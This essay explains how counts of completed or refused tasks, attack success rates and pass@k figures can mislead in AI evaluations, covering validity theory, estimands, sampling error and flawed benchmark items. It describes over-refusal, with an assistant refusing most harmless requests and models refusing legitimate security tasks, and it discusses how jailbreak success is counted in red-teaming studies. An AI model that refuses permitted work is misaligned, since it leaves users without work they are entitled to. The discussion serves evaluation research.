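# Whether counts of completed or refused tasks measure what an AI evaluation claims to measure

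## What a count of completed or refused tasks is meant to show

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of tasks or prompts, called items, and scoring the results. The score is often a count, such as how many software bugs the system fixed, how many dangerous requests it refused, or how many attempts to trick it into a harmful answer worked. Developers, buyers and regulators read the count as a measure of a broader property, such as capability or safety. This is the target property, which psychologists call a construct. The fixed bug or the refusal is a proxy indicator, which testers count because they cannot observe the target property directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the target property.

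Suppose two chat assistants, A and B, each refuse 90 of the same 100 harmful requests. A tester then sends both 100 harmless requests, about getting rid of weeds or the plot of a detective novel, for example. A answers nearly all of them, while B refuses 90. B therefore refuses nine in ten requests whether or not they are harmful, and refusing at random at that rate would produce about the same score on the harmful set. Testers can't determine from that score alone whether an assistant recognises harmful requests, as A does, or refuses most requests of any kind, as B does. They need a second observation, such as the responses to harmless requests, to distinguish the two.

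How much this matters depends on what the tester means by "safe". The count is decent evidence that both assistants seldom hand over harmful material, and in that sense B is about as safe as A. But B's 90 refusals are no evidence that it can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

### The chain from outputs to a decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), a paper on educational testing, recommends writing out, as an argument, every inference that leads from a test-taker's responses to the conclusion drawn from them. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the approach, follows the argument from an observed performance to a score, then to a result for the test setting, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. For a refusal test, the argument goes from outputs to scored items, then to a rate, then to a claim about a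 property, and finally to a decision.

A grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output counts as a refusal, and graders make mistakes. A program that searches for apologetic phrases will mark a reply as a refusal even if dangerous instructions follow the apology. If a grader marks 90 of 100 replies as refusals but is wrong about ten of the 100, the true number of refusals could be anywhere from 80 to 100.

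The refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by the total number of requests in the test. It is meant to estimate the rate in a larger population of requests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this inference: the test data are independent of the model (so the developer did not train on them), the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 100 independent requests and a refusal rate of 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the 95% interval is roughly 84% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, it narrows to about 88% to 92%. If the 100 requests are really ten requests worded ten ways each, they carry less information than 100 separate requests, and the 84% to 96% interval is too narrow.

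For Assistant B, the next inference, from the rate to a property, fails. The rate is accurate, and a new sample of harmful requests would probably give a similar figure, but the claim that B recognises harm is still false.

The last link can fail even when the claim is true. Suppose that A recognises dangerous requests and declines them, and that a poison information service, whose staff ask about lethal doses all day, wants to buy it. Kane points out that validating an interpretation of a score does not by itself validate a use of it. Finding a use unsuitable does not invalidate the interpretation either, so the service would be right to reject A even though A's score would still mean what the tester took it to mean.

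These links are a convenient way to divide the argument, and other tests may need more of them. *The interpretation-use argument* notes that Kane's inferences are examples rather than a checklist. A test of an AI agent in a simulated office, for instance, needs an extra step from the simulation to a real office. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general structure as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Their procedure is to define the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

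### The same result again, or the right thing measured

If the tester repeats the test next week and B again refuses 90 harmful requests, the result is reliable, meaning that the same procedure gives the same number. Repetition doesn't make the result more valid, because it averages out only random variation. B's habit of refusing affects every run, so more runs would measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

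In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to the meaning of a score. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the target property. His examples include response sets, which are habits of answering in a certain way whatever the question. B is a pure case of a response set. The second is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow to capture the whole property. A refusal test made up of single messages is too narrow if the concern includes a user who works towards a harmful goal over ten turns of conversation. Messick thought both threats operate in every assessment, so finding one is a reason to ask how large it is and seldom a reason to discard the test.

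Safety tests also have reliability problems. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe that scores often change with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the grader. They add that when a benchmark (a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems) does report its variance, the labels treated as correct typically come from an automated labeller or another language model. A small error bar may then mean only that the labeller is consistent.

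Some claims about an AI system do not require inferring a hidden property. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes criteria, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, which a tester cannot. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion. The paper also separates a measurement from its interpretation and from the final claim. For example, "the system solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems" is a measurement, "it is proficient in competition algebra" is an interpretation, and "it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert" is a claim that goes far beyond the measurement. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes.

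Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a system scores well on it, claiming that the system can answer questions of this type mainly requires showing that the questions cover the subjects fairly and that the test conditions resemble those in the claim. Claiming that it can answer scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores correlate with other measures of scientific knowledge, such as real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA leaves open the main questions about whether a high score shows general reasoning ability, including whether it reflects reasoning or just specialised knowledge and memory. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on this work, summarises the method as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two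 match.

The same distinction applies to refusal counts. "It refused 90 of these 100 prompts" is a statement about a criterion. "It will refuse most of the harmful requests that our customers send" is about a different criterion, which the company could check against its logs. "It is safe" is about a construct, and the company could not determine from any log whether it is true.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

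The term "construct validity" comes from psychology. It was the chief innovation of an American Psychological Association committee that tried, between 1950 and 1954, to specify what a test publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which researchers still use to support their arguments.

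A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of all the items the tester cares about. AIR 2024, a test of how often models refuse harmful requests, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Yu and colleagues report that its designers compared three earlier benchmarks with those categories, and that the most comprehensive covered only 71% of the most detailed categories examined. A high refusal rate on that benchmark would have been no evidence about the missing categories, which included discrimination against protected groups.

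Criterion validity is how well a score predicts some other outcome of interest. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a worker's score on a block test may predict something the employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether the worker can manipulate blocks. For an AI benchmark such as GPQA, one could test whether systems with higher scores also do better on, say, a doctoral qualifying exam. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, though it would be fairly easy to collect.

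Construct validity matters when neither the full set of possible test items nor an outside criterion adequately defines the quality being measured. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Its makers present it as a test of informal reasoning. But solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model that misreads a question loses the same mark as one that reasons badly. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but that interpreting the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" needs more justification.

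Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how to explain a score with an imagined test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the aim is to predict sweating, the coefficient and a description of the study are enough. But if someone claims that X measures *anxiety proneness*, they must also consider rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further findings bear on which is right. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of relations one would expect from a theory. The harmless requests tested a rival explanation of assistant B's 90 in the same way. If B refused everything, it would refuse those too, and the tester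 could check whether it did.

The article also gives an encouraging example, the thermometer. The idea of temperature began with touch, which was at first the only way to check a mercury column. The column proved more consistent than touch and fitted other regularities, such as melting points, and a theory of heat eventually explained why. People now trust thermometers over touch. Yu and colleagues contrast temperature with AI safety scales, which have no fixed point like the freezing point of water, so halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. They are right about current safety scores, but the history of the thermometer suggests that a crude first measure can still develop into a good one if people keep checking it against other things.

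### Two views of what validity is

Theorists still disagree about what the word "valid" applies to. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test and the world, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it. This view is attractive here because it explains what is wrong with B: something other than sensitivity to harm caused the 90 refusals. It also gives researchers a reason to study the process that produces the answers, from which a table of correlations might distract them.

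The causal view is weakest on its first condition. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, says it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality, rather than behave in ways that resemble them. A defender of the causal view can reply that interpretability research, which looks for mechanisms inside models, may find the attribute. Freiesleben answers that this research has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and has not yet made the case for something as broad as reasoning. A stricter defender could accept that and conclude that benchmarks do not measure capabilities at all. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, since people find it useful to talk about capabilities when predicting what models do.

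Messick and Kane treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, so one test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick also considers the social consequences of testing when judging validity. Kane stresses that support should be proportionate to the claim, since ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but harder to validate. Critics, including Borsboom, object that validity then covers so many considerations that it becomes hard to say where anyone has established it. Freiesleben objects that the approach gives little help in working out what "reasoning" or "morality" is, so he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network for that.

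The two views conflict less than their advocates' tone suggests. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat them as complementary, since one explains what validity is and the other explains how to argue for it. Someone deciding whether to trust a refusal rate will probably get further with Kane, because his method lays out what to write down and check without first settling whether a model has harmlessness inside it. It is still worth routinely asking the causal question of what made the rate high.

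### What benchmark designers do in practice

Two reviews indicate how often the people who build these tests attend to any of this. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

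Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% randomly sampled any of their items from a defined space of tasks, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. So the second link of the chain usually goes unchecked too, even though the mathematics for it is in textbooks.

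Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This figure is itself a proxy, because it counts any article that offered evidence, even if the evidence is thin. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few percentage points between two practices means little. The 16% figure is too far below an acceptable level for this disagreement to matter. A more important limit is that the review covers only conference papers, and many of the tests that AI companies build and report for their own models never go through a conference.

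Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks (79%) use the share of items passed or failed as their main or only measure of safety. If two systems each fail 10 items in 100, one by producing ten insults and the other by producing ten workable recipes for a toxin, pass-or-fail scoring gives them the same result. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

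The review also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and the remaining seven do neither. Testing for known risks is not a fault in itself, but readers can mistake a good result for evidence of safety in general, and only 72 of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also found that benchmarks that supposedly measure the same safety concept often rank models differently.

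AIR 2024 is a careful test, but it supports its grading better than the conclusions drawn from its refusal rates. A language model grades each reply 0, 0.5 or 1, and the refusal rate is the share of replies that earn a 1. The grader agreed closely with human judgements (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). However, Yu and colleagues note that AIR 2024 reports an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval. Language models wrote most of the prompts, which people then reviewed, and every test is a single exchange. AIR 2024 relates its results to actual regulations, which few other evaluations attempt, but it does not discuss how a refusal rate translates into risk once a system is in use.

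### Why testers count anyway

In the early decades of AI, researchers promised machine translation or object recognition within months or years and did not deliver. Their main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, could not easily judge whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which consisted of a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and a score on unseen data. Counting errors on unseen data was a much better way to judge progress than taking a researcher's word for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarking to the agency's decision to adopt this framework.

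Task counts are still easy to repeat and compare. Once the prompts and an automatic grader exist, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test cheaply, and every model faces the same items. There is also some evidence that higher counts reflect real progress. Salaudeen and colleagues note that new training methods that raise scores across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks, but that a good score does not always carry over to reliable performance in the real world.

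A count may be enough to support a narrow claim. If olympiad scores reliably predict scores on a linear algebra exam, someone who only wants to predict the exam scores can use them without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether an update weakened an assistant's safeguards can give the same 100 harmful requests to the old and new versions. The developer can interpret a drop from 90 refusals to 60 without a theory of safety.

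## Stating the claim and the exact quantity to count

A developer who sees refusals fall from 90 to 60 after an update can attribute the drop to the update only if both counts come from the same test. Suppose the tester sent each of 100 harmful requests to the old version once and to the new version five times, and counted a refusal by the new version only if it refused all five times. If an assistant independently refuses each attempt with probability 0.9, it refuses all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The count would therefore fall from 90 to about 60 even if the update had changed nothing.

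### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines such mismatches in red teaming, where testers attack a system to find out how it misbehaves. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a grader judged that an attempt succeeded. The paper compares these rates with survival rates in an imagined medical trial, where 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on standard care are alive after three years.

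"More of the treated patients survived" is a descriptive claim about only the people in the trial, and the trial's records are enough to check it. "The treatment would raise three-year survival among patients in general" is an inferential claim, so the researchers must at least show that chance is unlikely to explain the difference in survival. "The new treatment is superior" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is a good enough measure of superiority, given side effects and perhaps cost.

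Claims about refusals divide in the same way. A claim can describe how many of 100 prompts a model refused, predict how often it will refuse customers' requests, or judge whether it is safe. People tend to quote the count when they mean to make a judgment about safety.

The 65% in the trial is an estimate, a number computed from observations. The estimand is the exact quantity researchers use the estimate to learn about. In the trial, it is α = E[Y(3)], the average of Y(3) over the whole patient population, where Y(3) is 1 if a patient on the treatment is alive after three years and 0 otherwise. For the simplest attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that the system's response to a harmful prompt drawn at random from a defined population meets the definition of success. To define this estimand, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population the prompts come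 from, what access and resources the attacker has, and how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the rates are valid measurements of their estimands and the estimands themselves are worth comparing. They call the second condition conceptual coherence. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on standard care would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled. They say that no reasonable medical study would do this, but that red-teaming studies often do something similar.

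Comparisons between types of risk often have this problem. If a system complies with 80% of prompts about adult content and 30% of prompts about crime, the adult-content prompts may have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets came from real user traffic, because the rates would then measure how often the system complies with each type of request in practice.

### At least one success, or success every time

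An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using software tools. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent with any of these three figures.

Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced pass^k because a business needs its agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Pass@k suits a claim about what a system can do, if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer with good automatic tests can run five attempts and keep one that passes, but a customer who wants a refund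 usually gets one attempt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in calling pass^k, the probability of succeeding on all k attempts, "the true measure of production readiness" for agents that work without a human, because any agent that sometimes fails will have a pass^k near zero if k is large enough. The tester therefore has to justify k from the number of consecutive successes the job requires.

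A persistent user needs only one harmful answer, so a system's safeguards withstand ten attempts only if the system refuses all ten. A system that refuses each attempt with probability 0.9 will refuse all ten only 35% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to test a claim that safeguards withstand ten attempts by counting an attack as successful if any attempt works.

To estimate these quantities, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimates are

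pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts, six successes and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Six pairs contain only failures and 15 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87 and pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33. The true values for a success probability of 0.6 are 0.84 and 0.36. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@k, the estimate is correct on average over many evaluations, though any one evaluation can miss. The attempts must also leave nothing behind that affects later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) spells out. If an agent cancels a booking on its first attempt, the tester has to restore the booking before the second.

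The tester should apply the formulas to each task and then average the results, because the average success rate alone doesn't determine either quantity. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each task has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%, while one that always completes 60 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 40 scores 60% on both. Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured a coding agent that fixed 34.4% of software problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If every problem had been equally hard for the agent, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%.

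The choice of rule can also change which system ranks first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of several recent models on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20. A buyer has to decide which of these quantities matters before asking which model is best.

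### Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear failure of conceptual coherence in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attack methods on the same Llama 2 chat model. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method by generating 392 responses to each harmful prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the response most likely to be a success, and the grader judged that one. For the rival method, the grader judged one response per prompt. The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at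 least one success in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The new method may still be better, but these rates are poor evidence for it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the rival method 392 tries per prompt.

They also tested how much the counting rule contributed by itself, using 100 prompts from the original study and two Llama 2 chat models. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The single-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most extreme settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose markedly as the settings made responses more varied.

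The two rates differed because the chance of success fell for many prompts but rose from almost zero to a small value for others. When a prompt's chance rises from zero to 0.02, the average over all prompts barely changes, but the probability of at least one success in 49 responses to that prompt rises from zero to 63%. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the models more vulnerable, but the models were mostly no more vulnerable when measured one response at a time.

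A best-of-392 rate is sensible to report if the concern is an attacker who can automate hundreds of requests and recognise a success. It is less relevant to a service that suspends an account after three suspicious requests. Readers need to know how successes were counted, and papers often leave this unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for different calculations. Some count a goal as met if any version of the prompt works for it, while another computes a separate rate for each version and reports the highest. If there are three goals and three versions that each work for a different goal, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 33%.

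### Which attempts belong in the denominator

Suppose a system receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, answers 10 and runs out of time on the other 10. Its refusal rate is 80% if the tester keeps the timeouts in the denominator, 89% if the tester drops them, and 90% if the grading program counts any reply without harmful content as a refusal. The 90% figure is defensible for the claim that the system seldom provides harmful material, since the users whose requests timed out received nothing. The timeouts are not evidence for or against the claim that the system recognises harmful requests, so a tester making that claim should report them separately.

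Empty outputs cause a similar problem. Huang and colleagues noticed that their grader had marked some responses that contained only a placeholder as successful attacks, and they filtered those responses out. A different grading program might have scored them as refusals.

Leaving out whole tasks also changes the estimand. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. For version 4.0, its maintainers raised the time limit to eight hours per task, after which most of the remaining errors were refusals and outputs that exceeded a length limit. They also removed eight tasks, two of them because models refused to do them. Removing those two makes sense in a test of technical skill, but a security firm whose ordinary work provokes refusals would want them kept, because a refusal leaves its work undone. The maintainers treat such changes as a reason to rerun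 every system, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable.

Excluding tasks that failed because the testing equipment crashed can make a score less accurate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a setup for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which up to 6% of tasks failed because of such errors. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and six crash, dropping the crashes raises its score from 60% to 64%. But Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway, so 60% would be closer to the truth. Rerunning the crashed tasks with more memory is better than guessing whether the agent would have completed them.

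### Budgets, and the system that was tested

More memory can also make the test easier. When Anthropic tripled the memory and processing power available for each task, equipment errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, with no significant change in the score. Beyond that point, the agent began to complete tasks it could not complete before, for example by installing large software packages. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. Raising the limit helps agents that rely on resource-heavy tools more than agents that use few resources.

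The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an agent may process matters even more in some areas. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that the leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. A failure at the smaller budget may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

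Published scores often lack this information. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and that its leaderboard specified no token limit. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes the notation PASS@(k, T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds the agent may interact with its environment in each attempt.

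Monetary budgets need the same care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as total spending, including spending on failed attempts and human review, divided by the number of successes. If 100 attempts cost $2 each and 40 succeed, each success costs $5 before adding the cost of human review.

The tester must also say which system received the requests. A bare model might answer ten of 100 harmful requests, while the finished product filters the model's replies and blocks eight of those ten answers. The model's refusal rate is 90%, but the product withholds harmful material 98% of the time. A company that builds its own service on the model without the filter should plan on 90%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises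 testers to record whether safeguards were on and which provider ran the model. The provider matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when different providers run it. The advice is mainly for capability tests, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the same records.

Once these choices are made, a tester can state the estimand for a refusal test in one sentence, precisely enough that a second tester could measure the same thing. For example, it might be "the probability that the March release of the assistant, with its filters on, withholds harmful material on all ten attempts at a harmful request drawn at random from last year's customer logs".

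### Sampling error

A system that produces no harmful answers in 100 independent trials may still have a failure rate of about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 trials without a failure about one time in 20. This is the largest rate reasonably compatible with the result, and it comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 trials without a failure lower it to about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmful requests a year would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

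These figures assume independent trials, but repeats of one prompt are not independent. If the tester sends ten prompts ten times each and each prompt gets the same treatment every time, the 100 responses count as only ten observations. Ten observations with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of 26% across prompts. Usually the repeats agree only partly. With m repeats per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent trials. At m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 100 responses carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), citing a 2024 paper by Evan Miller, reports that standard errors that allow for such clustering can be more than three times as large as those evaluators typically report.

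How much it helps to repeat benchmark questions depends on the estimand, the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating each question many times can determine the fixed-set accuracy almost exactly, but it leaves some uncertainty about the larger population because the benchmark contains only a sample of it. NIST found pairs of models whose accuracy differed significantly on the fixed questions but not in the larger population.

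Bjarnason and colleagues ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 problems, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical spread they observed, a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These run counts account only for variation between runs on those 500 problems, so a researcher who wants to know whether the improvement carries over to other problems also needs to test more problems.

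A narrow confidence interval doesn't make a count valid, because more data reduce only random variation. Even with a million responses, Huang and colleagues would have been comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-response rate. A larger sample also wouldn't fix prompts that are not really harmful or graders that make more mistakes on one system than on another, both of which Chouldechova and colleagues also found. Anthropic makes the same point about hardware, whose effect is in addition to the 1 to 2 points in a simple interval. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the setups are known to match.

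In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that demanded too much or checks that tested too little. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. No confidence interval around the old scores was designed to reveal such a shift. But the ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings. The old scores were therefore good evidence about which agent was better, but much weaker evidence about what share of such tasks an agent could complete.

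## Checking that the test items represent the property

The easiest way to support a claim about the harmful requests in last year's customer logs is to draw requests from those logs at random. Benchmark designers seldom have a full set of cases to draw from, so they write their own items, reuse exam questions or ask a language model for examples. Bean and colleagues point out that these items are still a sample of a much larger set of possible items, and that validity depends on how designers choose them. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers.

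Employers have the same problem with hiring tests. Under US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence of content validity should consist of data showing that a test's content represents important aspects of the job. An AI tester can collect similar evidence by defining in writing the domain of requests or jobs that the claim covers, having experts label each test item against written criteria, and comparing the mix of items with the mix in that domain. The tester can also inspect the items that nearly every system fails or passes.

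### Coverage and weights

A domain such as "code generation" is too broad to check at once. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a benchmark search tool, suggests holding the ability fixed and varying one aspect of it, such as the programming language, to see which variants have few relevant items. The aspects that matter depend on the user. For example, a bank that runs on COBOL has little use for a test written entirely in Python.

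In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) checked coverage by matching tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks cluster in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management is 88% digital by their estimate but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. A language model did the matching, and its agreement with human checkers on a sample was about 90%, so matching errors are unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

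Suppose an agent completes 90% of programming tasks and 40% of management tasks. On a test with 80 programming tasks and 20 management tasks, it scores 80%. For a firm whose work is 30% programming and 70% management, the expected completion rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The tester can reweight the results like this for any customer, but the 40% comes from only 20 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 61%.

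Reweighting can't help if the test has no items of the relevant kind. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. The analysis found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful set

Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% to 94% in certain categories, such as adult content. One adult-content prompt asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, and answering it would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

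Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% for the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not break it for two. The one clear violation was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3, the model whose answers they examined, refused it. Most of the other prompts began with "Can you" or "Could you", so they could reasonably be read as questions about what the model is able to do.

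An assistant that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have an attack success rate of 90%. The share of harmful requests it complied with, however, would depend on how the tester labels the seven borderline prompts. It would be seven of eight, or 88%, if they count as harmful, and zero if they don't.

More generally, if a share h of the prompts is really harmful, an assistant that refuses exactly those prompts has an attack success rate of 1 − h, while an assistant that refuses everything has a rate of zero. The test counts answers to harmless prompts as successful attacks, so it would rank assistant B, which refuses nine in ten requests of any kind, as safer than assistant A, which recognises harm. The gap would grow with every harmless prompt in the set.

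The labels are one team's judgement, although the paper gives reasons for each prompt. A company that wants its assistant to stay out of campaigns could reasonably count all seven borderline prompts as harmful. It should put that rule in writing before the test, have at least two people apply it independently, and separately report the prompts they disagree on. The labels also go out of date when usage policies change, and OpenAI has changed its policy several times since Chu and colleagues published their paper.

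### Tests written for one particular fix

Faulty items can also make a correct solution count as a failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). A program then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as completed only if every test passes.

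The developers wrote the tests as part of their own fix, to confirm that it worked, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. In one task, the tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created for their fix but that isn't named in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load. In another task, the developers fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

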